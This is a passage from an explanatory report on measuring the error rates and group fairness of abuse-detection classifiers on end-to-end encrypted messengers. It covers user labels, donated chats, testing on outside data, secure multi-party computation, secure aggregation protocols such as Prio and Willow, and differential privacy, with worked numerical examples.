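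Shanmugam and Pierson tested their method on simulated data with known answers and then applied it to 400,000 comments from news websites. Its estimated rates of toxicity were highest among comments that mentioned transgender, Black, Muslim or homosexual people, which agrees with earlier research. On an encrypted messenger, phones would have to count the features of unreported messages too. The third assumption is also doubtful for the very groups that a fairness audit is about, because a reclaimed slur can be friendly in one community and abusive in another. Shanmugam and Pierson's checks can expose a bad fit, but passing them doesn't prove that the assumptions hold.

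#### Asking users on their own phones

A phone could show its user a few messages, some flagged and some not, and ask whether each one was abusive. It would add the answers to its local counts without sending any message to the provider. Scheffler and Mayer describe classifiers that show their results only to the user, and this method would apply the same idea to labels. It could cover direct chats, which the other methods mostly miss. There seems to be no published trial of it on an encrypted messenger.

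Because real misses are rare, even a low rate of labeling errors would distort the recall estimate. In group A, 0.2% of unflagged messages break the rule. If users also marked 1% of the harmless ones as abusive, by mistake or because their standards were stricter than the provider's, they would appear to have found six times as many misses as there are. Measured recall would be 40% instead of 80%. If users in another group with the same true rates marked only 0.5% of harmless messages, measured recall there would be 54%. A half-point difference in how often users mark harmless messages as abusive would create a recall gap of about 13 points. The same arithmetic applies to professional reviewers, so they too should label a sample of unflagged messages at least twice.

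Senders would be poor judges of their own messages, so the phone would have to ask recipients. The phone couldn't use this method for child abuse images, because no responsible provider would show them to users and ask whether they broke the rules.

#### Donated conversations

Donated chats contain both flagged and unflagged messages, so researchers can run a classifier on them, have people label the messages, and fill in all four cells of the confusion matrix. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) presents a tool for collecting these chats. Donors scan a code with their phone and choose which group chats to share, for up to two months before and two months after the visit. Software removes names, phone numbers and email addresses and blurs faces. The tool offers only groups with at least four members and some recent activity, and it never collects one-to-one conversations.

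These limits protect privacy, but they exclude a lot, including any insult sent in a one-to-one conversation. Donors in an Indian pilot had about 140 one-to-one conversations each and, on average, just over three groups that they could donate. *Synopsis* (2025) notes that private groups account for the overwhelming majority of WhatsApp messages, which makes donation more useful than collecting chats from public groups.

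Willingness to donate varies too. In August 2023, Garimella and Chauchard approached randomly selected people in one district of Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, and offered fairly large payments. Fewer than 15% donated, although more than half of those contacted weren't eligible, for example because they had no smartphone. The rate was almost three times as high in some groups, such as young men. In two Brazilian surveys, 25% and 18% of respondents said they would donate. Unlike in India, willingness in the second survey did not differ significantly by age, gender, education or income.

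Researchers can set quotas so that donors match the population, but the donated messages may still be unrepresentative. In the Indian pilot, Hindu and upper-caste donors had more large, active chat groups than Muslim and lower-caste donors, and so contributed more of them. An audit that pooled all the messages would mostly measure how the classifier treats the people with more to donate.

Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, used quotas for age, caste and religion and collected almost 5.2 million messages from 3,500 donors. Privacy restrictions kept them from labelling most of these messages. A professional fact-checker labelled only 2,019 items that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times", and found 401 cases of misinformation, 111 of hate speech and 116 of propaganda. Such items make up only about 1% of messages,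 so these figures are little help in estimating recall for the other 99%.

Who donates messages can affect what an audit measures. In an earlier study, *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp*, Garimella, Nayak and colleagues (2024) collected data from 164 groups, donated by 31 men in an Indian village. About 30% of the villagers were Muslim, but none of the donors were. Much of the viral misinformation in these groups stirred up hatred against Muslims. This data is better evidence of the abuse about Muslims that a classifier misses than reports from Muslims, who may never see what people write in these groups. But an audit can't use it to find out what abuse Muslims receive directly, or how often a classifier would wrongly flag their own messages.

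Removing senders' names also prevents an auditor from grouping messages by sender. The auditor can still group them by language, by the people they are about, or by donor, since donors state their own age, religion and other details. But nobody has asked the other members of the chat for their consent. *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) tested a tool based on users' consent and found that obtaining consent from the rest of the group remained an unsolved problem.

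Even a large, carefully labelled donation can mislead if people hold back abusive messages. Suppose that users in group A are half as likely to share an unflagged message if it is abusive. Reviewers will find violations in 0.1% of the sample instead of 0.2%, and estimated recall will be 89% instead of 80%. If users in group B share everything equally, the audit will show a gap of 9 points between two groups with the same recall. Holding messages back can also hide a real gap. If recall were 80% for group A and 67% for group B, and only group B held back abusive messages at this rate, the audit would estimate 80% for both. A larger sample would reduce random error but not this bias.

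### Can anyone know the error rate for material nobody has seen?

All these methods assume that reviewers have examples to judge. Wilde argues that having such examples is impossible in principle for new child abuse images. Engineers can test a hash-matching system against its list of confirmed images, but Wilde says a classifier for new material has "no answer sheet", because any image on the sheet would no longer be new. In Wilde's view, more research can't improve the error rate because there is no well-defined rate to improve. Wilde wants EU law to treat the two kinds of detection separately and to require a credible validation plan before anyone deploys a detector for new material.

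Wilde supports this with a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing. A sample of animals can show roughly what share of the population belongs to species that aren't in the sample, but not which species they are. The estimate also assumes the population doesn't change, but criminals change their behaviour to avoid detection.

The argument is weak for false positives. Testing for those requires harmless pictures, which are plentiful, and a reviewer can see that a flower isn't child abuse without having seen that flower before. Wilde's own article cites internal research by the North Rhine-Westphalian prosecutors on seized material, in which classifiers tuned to miss as little as possible wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of harmless items, including pictures of flowers. Family chats contain different pictures from seized computers, so the rate on a messenger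 could be quite different. A provider could estimate it before launch from a sample of pictures users agree to share, and afterwards from reviewed flags.

Wilde's argument is much stronger for recall. Still, "new" means new to the list or the classifier, and a trained analyst can recognise abuse in a picture that nobody has catalogued. A developer could stop training the classifier on a certain date, have analysts label images that the police discovered later, and test the classifier on those images, which would all be new to it.

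Good's result can help the developer set a lower limit on a classifier's recall without knowing what the unfamiliar images look like. Its simplest form uses the share of sampled images that are the only example of their type to estimate the share of all images whose type isn't in the sample. If 300 of 10,000 confirmed images were the only examples of their type, about 3% of all such images would belong to types that aren't in the sample. A classifier that caught 80% of the images of familiar types and missed all the others would still have a recall of about 78%.

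That calculation needs a random sample of all abuse images, and the police have only those found through reports, hash matches and seizures. The limit also depends on how broadly the developer defines a type, and it can fail as soon as offenders adapt. So Wilde is right that nobody can establish in advance how much undiscovered abuse a classifier will miss. But recall is still well defined, and testing the classifier on images discovered later measures part of it. A law could require that test together with a false positive rate. The existing EU rules on voluntary scanning stress false positives, which are easier to measure. Under those rules, the European Commission must consider whether technology is reducing "errors (false positives)", but the rules do not similarly mention misses.

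A test on later discoveries can be least reliable for the children who most need it. If the police rarely discover the abuse of children from a particular country or ethnic group, few pictures of those children will be in the training data or the test. The classifier may then be bad at recognising their abuse, but overall recall will barely change.

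## Testing the classifier on outside data and carrying the results over

An auditor who can't get enough labels from the encrypted service can test the classifier on outside data. The auditor collects material that people are allowed to view, such as public posts, donated chats or pictures the police have seized, and has people label it. The auditor then runs the classifier on this material and measures recall and FPR for each group, much as Hartmann and colleagues did with commercial hate-speech classifiers. To apply the results to the service, the auditor assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates there.

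Testing on outside data takes far fewer labels because the auditor can choose how many violations to include. With 1,000 violating messages from each of two groups and a true recall of 80% in both, chance would rarely produce a gap in measured recall of more than about 3.5 percentage points. The corresponding figure is nearly 9 points when reviewers read 20,000 private messages chosen at random.

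Recall and FPR carry over from the test to the service because recall is measured only on violating messages and FPR only on harmless ones, so neither depends on the share of violations in the test. Precision and calibration do depend on that share. If half the test messages are violations, a classifier with group A's recall of 80% and FPR of 0.202% has a precision of 99.7% in the test but only 80% on the service. Messages scored 0.8 might break the rule 80% of the time in that test but only 4% of the time on a service with a base rate of 1%.

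### What has to be the same in both places

For recall and FPR to carry over, scores must have the same distribution in the test and on the service *within each group and each true class*. For instance, if 1% of group B's harmless messages score above 0.5 in the test, 1% must do so on the service, and the same must hold for every other cutoff and for violating messages. Base rates and group sizes can differ. An auditor who cares only about flags needs these percentages to match only at the threshold, but has to test the model version that the phones run, with the same threshold and image compression.

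A different mix of violations is enough to break the assumption. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of open insults and 60% of implied ones, regardless of which group sends them. In a test where half of each group's insults are implied, recall is 75% for both groups. If 20% of the first group's insults on the service are implied and 80% of the second group's are, recall there is 84% for the first group and 66% for the second, an 18-point gap that the test would have missed.

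Test results can also fail to carry over because of differences in language. A test in English doesn't provide an error rate for Turkish, and even within one language, a classifier may score comments written for strangers on a news site differently from jokes between friends. The senders matter too, since a test set written by adults may contain little teenage slang.

Evasion mostly affects recall. CRIN's *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online* reports that researchers have described efficient attacks on all perceptual hash tools, in which small changes to a known abuse image stop the tool from recognising it. Testing on unaltered images would overestimate recall for people who use such attacks. If only some groups of offenders know how to use them, the test would also misestimate the difference in recall between groups.

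Error rates can change greatly even between two sets of ordinary photographs. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers for sexual or otherwise offensive pictures ("not safe for work", or NSFW). The test photographs showed people and came from Conceptual Captions, a collection gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO, which is labelled with everyday objects. All the photographs were supposed to be harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive.

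| Classifier | Women, Conceptual Captions | Men, Conceptual Captions | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged women 28 times as often as men in one collection and six times as often in the other. Its false-positive rate for men hardly changed between the two, so an auditor couldn't correct for the difference by scaling both rates by the same factor. An auditor who tested it on one collection and assumed the same ratio for the other would have been badly wrong, and there is no reason to think that family chats resemble either collection.

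The women's rate was never lower than the men's in these photographs, but with paintings the direction of the gap can also change. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports how often three classifiers wrongly flagged artistic nudes. One classifier flagged 50.8% of the works from before 1800 that showed women and 42.0% of those that showed men. For works from 1800 to 1850, it flagged 45.5% of those showing women and 55.7% of those showing men.

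### From a flag rate to a base rate

If the error rates do carry over, the auditor can combine them with the flag rate on the service to estimate how many messages there break the rule. As before, the flag rate *f* equals *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is the base rate. Subtracting the FPR from both sides gives f − FPR = p × (recall − FPR), and so:

p = (f − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For group A, it gives (1% − 0.202%) / (80% − 0.202%) = 1%, which is the true base rate. Precision is then p × recall / f, or 80%. The auditor can fill in all four cells for group A, including the 2,000 missed violations, without anyone reading a message on the service.

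Errors in the tested rates carry over to the estimates. If the test wrongly measured group A's FPR as 0.4%, the estimated base rate would be 0.75% and the estimated precision 60%.

An auditor also needs a separate test for each group. Suppose the test set had no group labels and gave a single FPR of 0.236%, the true rate for the two groups combined. Applying that rate to each group would give a precision of 77% for group A and 88% for group B, although the true precision is 80% for both.

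When violations are rare, errors in recall change the estimated base rate but barely affect the estimated precision, which depends almost entirely on the flag rate and the FPR. If the test put group A's recall at 70% instead of 80%, the estimated base rate would rise to 1.14%, but the estimated precision would still be 80%.

Two checks can show that an FPR measured on outside data is wrong for the service. The simpler one is to look for impossible results. If a messenger flagged 1% of women's photographs and an auditor used CLIP-classifier's FPR of 18.53% on Conceptual Captions, with a recall of 80%, the formula would give a base rate of about −29%. The other check requires a random sample of reviewed flags. If reviewers find that 60% of group A's flags are correct, the FPR on the service must be about 0.4%, and a tested rate of 0.2% doesn't carry over. Reviewed flags can't be used to check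 recall in this way.

### Why the correction fails for rare content

Suppose one item in 100,000 breaks the rule, recall is 80% and the FPR is 0.1%. Out of 10 million items, 100 are violations, and the classifier catches 80 of them. It also wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless items. A 1% relative error in the FPR therefore amounts to about 100 flags, more than the 80 true positives.

| FPR measured in the test | Estimated violations per 100,000 items |
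|---|---|
| 0.099% | 2.25 |
| 0.100% (the true figure) | 1.00 |
| 0.101% | −0.25 |

Measuring an FPR of 0.1% with a standard error of 1% of its value requires about 10,000 false positives, and therefore about 10 million harmless items, for each group. Even that would be too imprecise, as the table shows. A larger test would reduce the random error but not the error from using the wrong kind of pictures. That error can be large, since the FPR for women differed by a factor of 3.6 between Leu and colleagues' two collections.

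The auditor can still learn something about false positives. With any of the three rates in the table, estimated precision is below 2%. Because almost every flag is wrong, the flag rate is within 1% of the true FPR. An auditor who knows that violations are this rare can therefore divide one group's flag rate by another's to get the ratio of their FPRs almost exactly, without a test set.

### Testing a secret model on secret data

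The company may not want to give outsiders its model, and the people who hold the test data may not be allowed to give it to the company. Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues (2022) built PrivFair, software for this situation that uses secure multi-party computation. Unlike the basic test in *Blind Justice*, PrivFair hides all the test data as well as the model.

It splits each secret number into random-looking pieces, as *Blind Justice* does. The version with three servers makes three pieces and gives each server a different two of them. No server can work out the secret alone, but any two could do so together. The audit then takes four steps:

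1. The company splits up its model's parameters, and the auditor splits up every test item along with its label and group.
2. The servers run the classifier on these pieces. The prediction for each item also comes out in pieces.
3. For each item the servers multiply truth, prediction and group, all recorded as 0 or 1. A false positive in the group coded 1 is (1 − truth) × prediction × group. This equals 1 for a harmless, flagged item from that group and 0 for everything else.
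4. The servers add up the products, divide the totals to get recall and FPR for each group, and send their pieces of the results to the auditor, who puts them together.

The rates and the counts behind them stay hidden from the servers. Adding secret numbers takes little work, but multiplying them takes more, so Pentyala and colleagues rearranged the formulas to need only four multiplications per item and class. Adding and subtracting those four products gives all the true and false positives and negatives for both groups. The results match those of an unencrypted test.

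They timed an equalized-odds audit of a small model that recognises emotions in faces, using 56 images:

| | Servers follow the protocol but may snoop | Servers may also cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers, at most one of them corrupt | 30 seconds | 3 minutes 19 seconds |
| Two parties, each trusting only itself | 1 hour 38 minutes | 11 hours 52 minutes |

Classifying the images took nearly all of this time. In the slowest setting, the fairness calculation took less than four minutes of the almost 12 hours. A credit-scoring model with only 47 parameters took between 1.4 seconds and four minutes for 200 people.

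Pentyala and colleagues expect running time to grow in proportion to the number of test items and the number of parameters. If so, testing the emotion model, which has 1.48 million parameters, on 10,000 images would take between 1.5 and 10 hours with three servers, and 88 days in the strictest two-party setting. The smallest of Leu and colleagues' nudity classifiers takes up 85 megabytes, which suggests about 14 times as many parameters, so the three-server audit would take between 21 hours and six days. That is acceptable for a yearly audit, but a rare violation requires 10 million images, which would take two months for each group even with the smaller emotion model in the fastest setting.

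Much of this procedure may be unnecessary if the classifier runs on phones. Every user already has a copy of the model, and an auditor who can extract it can test it on an ordinary computer where the data is kept. PrivFair is more useful for a model that stays on a server. It doesn't prove that the company submitted the same model it runs on the service.

### What REPHRAIN could examine

In September 2021 the British government launched the Safety Tech Challenge Fund, which paid five companies to build prototypes that would find or prevent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on encrypted services. At the government's request, REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harm and privacy, evaluated the prototypes without any test data. Peersman, Tomas Llanos and colleagues published the results in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection Tools* (2023) and describe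 the work as the first independent, public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online.

The evaluators published draft criteria in March 2022, invited comments, and settled on nine categories that July. In slides about the project, Peersman and colleagues list three questions under fairness:

- How well does the tool work on material showing victims of different ages, genders and ethnicities?
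- Do the developers correct for bias only in their data, or also in how the tool operates and what it produces?
- Did the developers involve a variety of affected groups in the design?

Another category, on performance, asks how the developers define and measure false positives and how realistic their test data is.

The first fairness question calls for recall by group, and the evaluators had no way to measure it. They worked from project descriptions, fortnightly progress reports, a list of risks and meetings with the suppliers, and recorded which safeguards were present or absent. Eerke Boiten, a professor at De Montfort University, describes the limits in *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (2023), on the blog Bentham's Gaze. The team had no access to code or testing, couldn't establish false positive or false negative rates, and stated that it had been prevented from evaluating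 the tools' effectiveness. (Boiten sat on the panel that awarded REPHRAIN its grant and admires the evaluation, though not the prototypes.)

The developers lacked evidence too. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Bugs still considered harmful*, whose writer also co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets*, only one team had real abuse material for training or testing, and that team was matching files against a list of known images. The teams building classifiers for new abuse material therefore could not have measured recall on it.

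Boiten reports that they used substitutes instead, with one project relying on adult material and two combining a nudity detector with an estimate of age from the face. The second approach can fail at several steps. Suppose the nudity detector flags 90% of abuse images, 60% of those show a usable face, and the age estimator classifies 90% of those faces as children's. Recall is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 49%, although each component has 90% recall in its own tests. If the age estimator correctly classifies only 70% of children's faces in one ethnic group, recall for that group falls to 38%.

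REPHRAIN's criteria have had more influence than its findings on the prototypes could have had. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) recommends using the criteria to assess other tools, but concludes that client-side scanning should be rejected. Safe Online, which invests in child protection, reports the REPHRAIN researchers' view that existing tools often perform worse on victims from under-represented backgrounds because the training data lacks variety. Safe Online gives no error rates and adds that no diverse benchmark datasets exist for comparing tools.

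### Tests by age and skin tone

The closest evidence on age comes from Leu and colleagues' tests on harmless photographs. Two of their three classifiers had their highest false positive rate for children under 15, and the third had its highest for people aged 15 to 29. CLIP-distance wrongly flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children and 4.0% of those of adults aged 30 to 64. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes, which is worrying for a family chat. Some of the other rates are based on very few flagged pictures. For example, NSFW-CNN's 1.1% for children is eight of 745.

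All three classifiers wrongly flagged pictures of people with lighter skin more often than pictures of people with darker skin. For CLIP-classifier on Conceptual Captions, the rates were 8.4% and 1.9%. A classifier that gives lower scores to all pictures of darker-skinned people would wrongly flag fewer of them, but it would also miss more abuse of darker-skinned children. Leu and colleagues couldn't check whether the three classifiers miss more of this abuse. They didn't measure recall because they had no reliable set of explicit images and had ethical concerns about downloading one.

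*Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter et al., 2024) used real abuse material. Every round of testing included people of each age group and sex, but the collection was unbalanced in both respects, and one category of abuse had fewer than 50 images. If 50 images were split evenly between two groups, each with a true recall of 80%, chance could produce a 20-point gap in measured recall. The harmless images were unusually difficult because most showed naked adults or children or soft erotica, so an FPR measured on them would probably be too high for ordinary family photographs.

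Better labels for skin tone would make future tests more informative. Leu and colleagues had only "lighter" and "darker", with about eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 42,000 images labelled on a ten-tone scale and a model that assigns tones to new pictures. By a weighted measure, the model comes within one tone of the correct tone about 90% of the time. That should be accurate enough to compare the classifier's error rates at the two ends of the scale, but the model could assign many pictures to a neighbouring tone, which would make differences between adjacent tones harder to detect.

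## Adding up results from users' devices without seeing any one of them

To find out how a classifier behaves on the encrypted service itself, rather than on outside data, an auditor needs counts from users' phones. But the provider can learn something about a person's chats even from a bare count, such as five flags on that person's phone. Secure aggregation avoids this by revealing only the sum of many phones' counts.

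### One round of an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to compare languages on a messenger whose classifier runs on recipients' phones. One monthly round has five steps:

1. The app scores each incoming message and compares the score with the threshold.
2. It detects the language of the message and looks up the recipient's judgement, if the recipient gave one.
3. It adds 1 to the matching cell of a table. A Turkish message that scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.7, and that the recipient judged harmless, goes under "Turkish, flagged, harmless".
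4. At the end of the month, the app disguises every number in the table and sends the result.
5. The servers add up the disguised tables. The disguises cancel out, which leaves the total for each cell.

Each language needs six counts, because a message can be flagged or unflagged and, in either case, violating, harmless or unlabelled. Ten languages therefore need 60 counts. Every phone has to send all 60, because leaving out the zeros would reveal which languages its owner reads. The auditor also has to avoid overcounting group messages. A message in a group of 50 reaches 49 phones, so each phone should count it with a probability of one in 49.

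### Splitting each count between two servers

In *Blind Justice*, the regulator and the company each held half of a user's secret answer. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) uses the same kind of splitting to add up numbers from millions of devices. Suppose three phones have 2, 0 and 5 messages in one cell, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. Each phone picks a random number for server 1, then calculates the number for server 2 that makes the pair add up to its count.

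| | True count | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone 1 | 2 | 61 | 41 |
| Phone 2 | 0 | 17 | 83 |
| Phone 3 | 5 | 88 | 17 |
| Total after wrapping around | 7 | 66 | 41 |

The servers publish only their totals, 66 and 41. These add up to 107, which wraps around to 7, the correct sum. The number 61 gives server 1 no information about phone 1's count, because 61 was equally likely whatever that count was. The arithmetic has to wrap around at a number larger than any possible total, since a true total of 107 would otherwise also appear as 7.

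The counts stay private as long as at least one of the servers' operators is honest and doesn't pool its numbers with the other's. But in this simple version, a faulty phone could send two numbers that add up to 60 without either server detecting the error. Prio therefore makes each phone attach a proof that its numbers are within the permitted range, though the proof can't show that they are true. The phone splits the proof between the servers too, and they check it together by exchanging a few hundred bytes.

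The method takes little enough computation to use in an audit. For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh measured 26 milliseconds of work on the user's device and under two milliseconds per submission on the servers.

### Masks that cancel, and phones that disappear

A provider with no second organisation to run a server can instead use random masks to hide each phone's count. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol in which every pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its count and the other subtracts.

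With the same three phones, suppose phones 1 and 2 agree on a mask of 30, phones 1 and 3 on 45, and phones 2 and 3 on 12. Phone 1 sends 2 + 30 + 45 = 77. Phone 2 sends 0 − 30 + 12, which wraps around to 82. Phone 3 sends 5 − 45 − 12, which wraps around to 48. The server adds 77, 82 and 48 to get 207, which wraps around to 7. This is the sum of the phones' original values, 2, 0 and 5, because each mask was added once and subtracted once.

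If phone 3 loses its connection before sending anything, the server has only 77 + 82, which wraps around to 59. The correct sum for the two remaining phones is 2, and the other 57 comes from the masks they share with phone 3. To prepare for this, Bonawitz and colleagues have each phone split the key that generates its masks into pieces and give one to every other phone. Rebuilding the key takes a set number of pieces, and fewer reveal nothing about it. The remaining phones send the server their pieces of phone 3's key, and the server uses them to recalculate the 57 and subtract it.

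Rebuilding the masks is risky because phone 3 may only have been slow. If its 48 arrived after the server had rebuilt its masks, the server could add 57 and read the phone's count, 5. Each phone therefore also adds a private mask and gives pieces of it to the other phones, as it does with its key. If a phone reported in time, the others release the pieces of its private mask. If it dropped out, they release the pieces of its key. Honest phones never release both for the same phone.

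All this takes four rounds of messages, or five if the server might cheat, and phones have to wait for one another. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which phones check in at ten a second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes more than 15 minutes, and the earliest may have gone offline by then.

Dropouts cause much less trouble with two servers. A phone that never reports is missing from the total, but no other phone's numbers depend on it. However, this approach requires a second organisation that can process every report and that users trust not to collude with the provider.

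*Willow* needs only one main server and one message from each phone. The phones encrypt their tables so that the server can add them up without decrypting them. A small committee, which could consist of other phones, then helps the server decrypt the total. A phone can go offline as soon as it has sent its table. The committee can lose some of its members, but a majority must be honest. With tables of 100,000 numbers, each phone uploaded less than 500 kilobytes. The committee also has to check that the server hasn't dishonestly counted anyone twice. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce that work in *WillowFold*.

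### From totals to rates

Phones should send counts rather than rates, because most phones have no flags in a given month and so have no precision to report. The auditor should add up the counts before dividing to get each rate.

The unlabelled cells matter too. Suppose the totals for group B of the running example come back like this:

| | Judged violating | Judged harmless | Unlabelled | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
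| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 996 | 195,000 | 196,000 |

The flag rate is 4,000 out of 200,000, or 2%, and precision is 400 out of 500, or 80%. An auditor who looked only at labelled messages would calculate a recall of 400 out of 404, or 99%, and an FPR of 100 out of 1,096, or 9%. Both are badly wrong, because users labelled one in eight flagged messages but only about one in 200 unflagged messages.

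The auditor should scale up each row separately, as Cronin and Vickers did with biopsy results. If 80% of the 4,000 flags are correct, there are 3,200 correct flags and 800 wrong ones. If 0.4% of the unflagged messages are violations, the classifier missed 784. Recall is then 3,200 out of 3,984 violations, or 80%, and the FPR is 800 out of about 196,000 non-violating messages, or 0.41%. Scaling up works only if the labelled messages in each row are typical of that row. The recall figure is also based on just four missed violations among the labelled messages, so it is a rough estimate even if the sum is exact.

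### What score histograms add

Calibration and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) cannot be computed from counts of flagged and unflagged messages alone. The ROC curve plots recall against FPR at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the chance that a random violating message scores higher than a random harmless one. Computing the AUC directly would require comparing messages on different people's phones. Cormode and Markov (2022), in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*, avoid this by using a histogram, for which each phone counts its violating and harmless messages by score band.

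Here are invented totals for a random sample of 1,000 labelled messages from one group:

| Score band | Average score | Violating | Harmless | Share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.10 | 30 | 570 | 5% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.40 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.60 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.90 | 80 | 20 | 80% |

(To get the average scores, phones would also send the sum of the scores in each band.)

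The expected calibration error is the average gap between the score and the share of violations, weighted by the number of messages in each band. The gaps are 5, 20, 10 and 10 percentage points, and the bands hold 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the messages, so the error is 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9 points. The classifier's scores are too high in every band.

For the AUC, the auditor pairs each of the 200 violating messages with each of the 800 harmless ones, which makes 160,000 pairs. With *p* violating and *n* harmless messages in a band, and *P* and *N* in total, Cormode and Markov's formula is:

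AUC ≈ [sum over bands of p × (harmless messages in lower bands + n / 2)] / (P × N)

The violating message is in the higher band in 121,700 pairs. The two messages share a band in another 27,600, and the formula counts half of these because the histogram doesn't show which message scored higher. The estimate is 84.7%, but the true AUC could be from 76% to 93%. Using more bands narrows this range. If every band holds the same number of messages, the error is at most 1 / (2 × the number of bands), so 50 bands keep it within one percentage point. If scores are spread fairly smoothly, the error shrinks with the square of the number of bands.

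To find bands of equal size without seeing any scores, the server first collects counts for each half of the scale, then for each quarter, each eighth and so on, and uses these counts to locate the bands' boundaries.

A classifier can have equal AUCs across groups and still treat them unequally. If it scored every message in one dialect 0.2 too high, the order of the messages within that dialect would stay the same, and so would the AUC for that dialect. But the false positive rate would rise, and the calibration table would show the problem.

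### Why exact totals may need noise

An exact total can expose someone's data when very few phones contribute to it. If only one phone in a batch receives messages in Maltese, the Maltese totals are that phone's counts. Even when many phones contribute, someone who knows the counts from all but one can subtract them from the total to find the last phone's counts. A provider could do this by adding fake phones whose counts it chose. Differential privacy limits what the totals reveal about any one phone by adding random noise.

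With *local noise*, each phone randomises its own answer before sending it, so the method doesn't need secure aggregation. With *distributed noise*, each phone adds only a little noise, far too little to hide its own count. Secure aggregation hides the individual counts, and the noise from all the phones adds up to what a trusted party would have added to the total.

Distributed noise gives a much more accurate total than local noise. If a million phones each report one yes-or-no fact with an epsilon of 1, the total has a standard deviation of about 1.4 with distributed noise and about 960 with local noise. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh illustrate the problem with local noise using a sensitive app that 1% of a million phones have installed. If each phone flips its answer 49% of the time, the analyst has about a one-in-three chance of wrongly concluding that nobody has the app. With a flip rate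 of only 10%, the analyst gets a good total but also sees nine out of ten people's true answers.

Distributed noise depends on enough phones finishing the round, because each phone that drops out removes its share of the noise. With two servers, each server can instead add the full amount of noise to its own total. This protects the result even if one server leaves its noise out, but makes the result noisier than necessary if both servers add it.

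### How many devices an audit needs

Cormode and Markov worked out how the error in each measure shrinks as more devices take part. In their table, *M* is the number of devices, each with one labelled item, *B* is the number of score bands, and *h* is how many times the server halves the scale to find the bands. The entries leave out constant factors, so they show how the errors scale but not their exact size.

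| Measure | Exact totals | Distributed noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision or recall, fixed threshold | 0 | 1 / (εM) | 1 / (ε√M) |
| Precision or recall, threshold chosen later | 1 / B | 1 / (εM)^(2/3) | 1 / (ε^(2/3) M^(1/3)) |
| AUC | 1 / B² | (1/ε + 1/B) / M | h / (ε√M) |
| Expected calibration error | 1 / M^(1/3) | 1 / M^(1/3) | 1 / (ε^(1/2) M^(1/4)) |

To reduce the error in precision to a tenth, an auditor needs ten times as many devices with distributed noise and 100 times as many with local noise. The same reduction in calibration error takes 1,000 times as many devices, even with exact totals, because each band contains only a sample of messages. This sampling error is so large that distributed noise adds little to it.

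The researchers tested the method on three datasets from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Each dataset had 600,000 to a million rows, and they treated every row as a separate device. They didn't compare groups of people. With local noise, the error in AUC could be kept below 0.005, small enough to tell whether a new classifier beats the old one by 0.01. Overall, 10,000 to 100,000 devices gave good accuracy under noise. A fairness audit would need roughly that many devices in each group, all with labelled items.

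These results also depend on violating and harmless items both being reasonably common. Cormode and Markov assume this to simplify their proofs, and they name hate speech as an exception. In their proof for recall, the error under local noise, before simplification, is about √M / (ε × the number of violating items). With 100,000 devices and an epsilon of 1, that is 0.6 percentage points if half the items are violations, but 32 points if 1% are, which makes local noise close to useless for rare content at this scale. With distributed noise, the error at a base rate of 1% is still only about 0.1 points.

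Because violations are rare, bands that each hold the same number of messages are also a poor choice. If the auditor divided group A's million messages into 100 such bands, all 10,000 flagged messages would fall into the top one. The AUC would still be accurate, but the auditor couldn't check whether messages scored 0.8 and 0.95 were equally well calibrated. Narrow bands near and above the threshold, with wide ones further below it, would work better.

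### Systems that already do this

#### Prio and the internet standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force is preparing a technical standard for the internet based on Prio. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones and servers exchange the data. The October 2026 version is still a draft. A companion draft, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), specifies the cryptography.

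The protocol uses exactly two servers. Each phone encrypts one share of its report for each server and sends both to the "leader", which forwards the "helper" its share without being able to read it. A phone can prove that it sent a row of numbers with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, which an audit needs to place one message in one cell. The servers count each report only once and release each batch's total only once. If they released it again after adding a late report, anyone could subtract the old total from the new one and read the late report.

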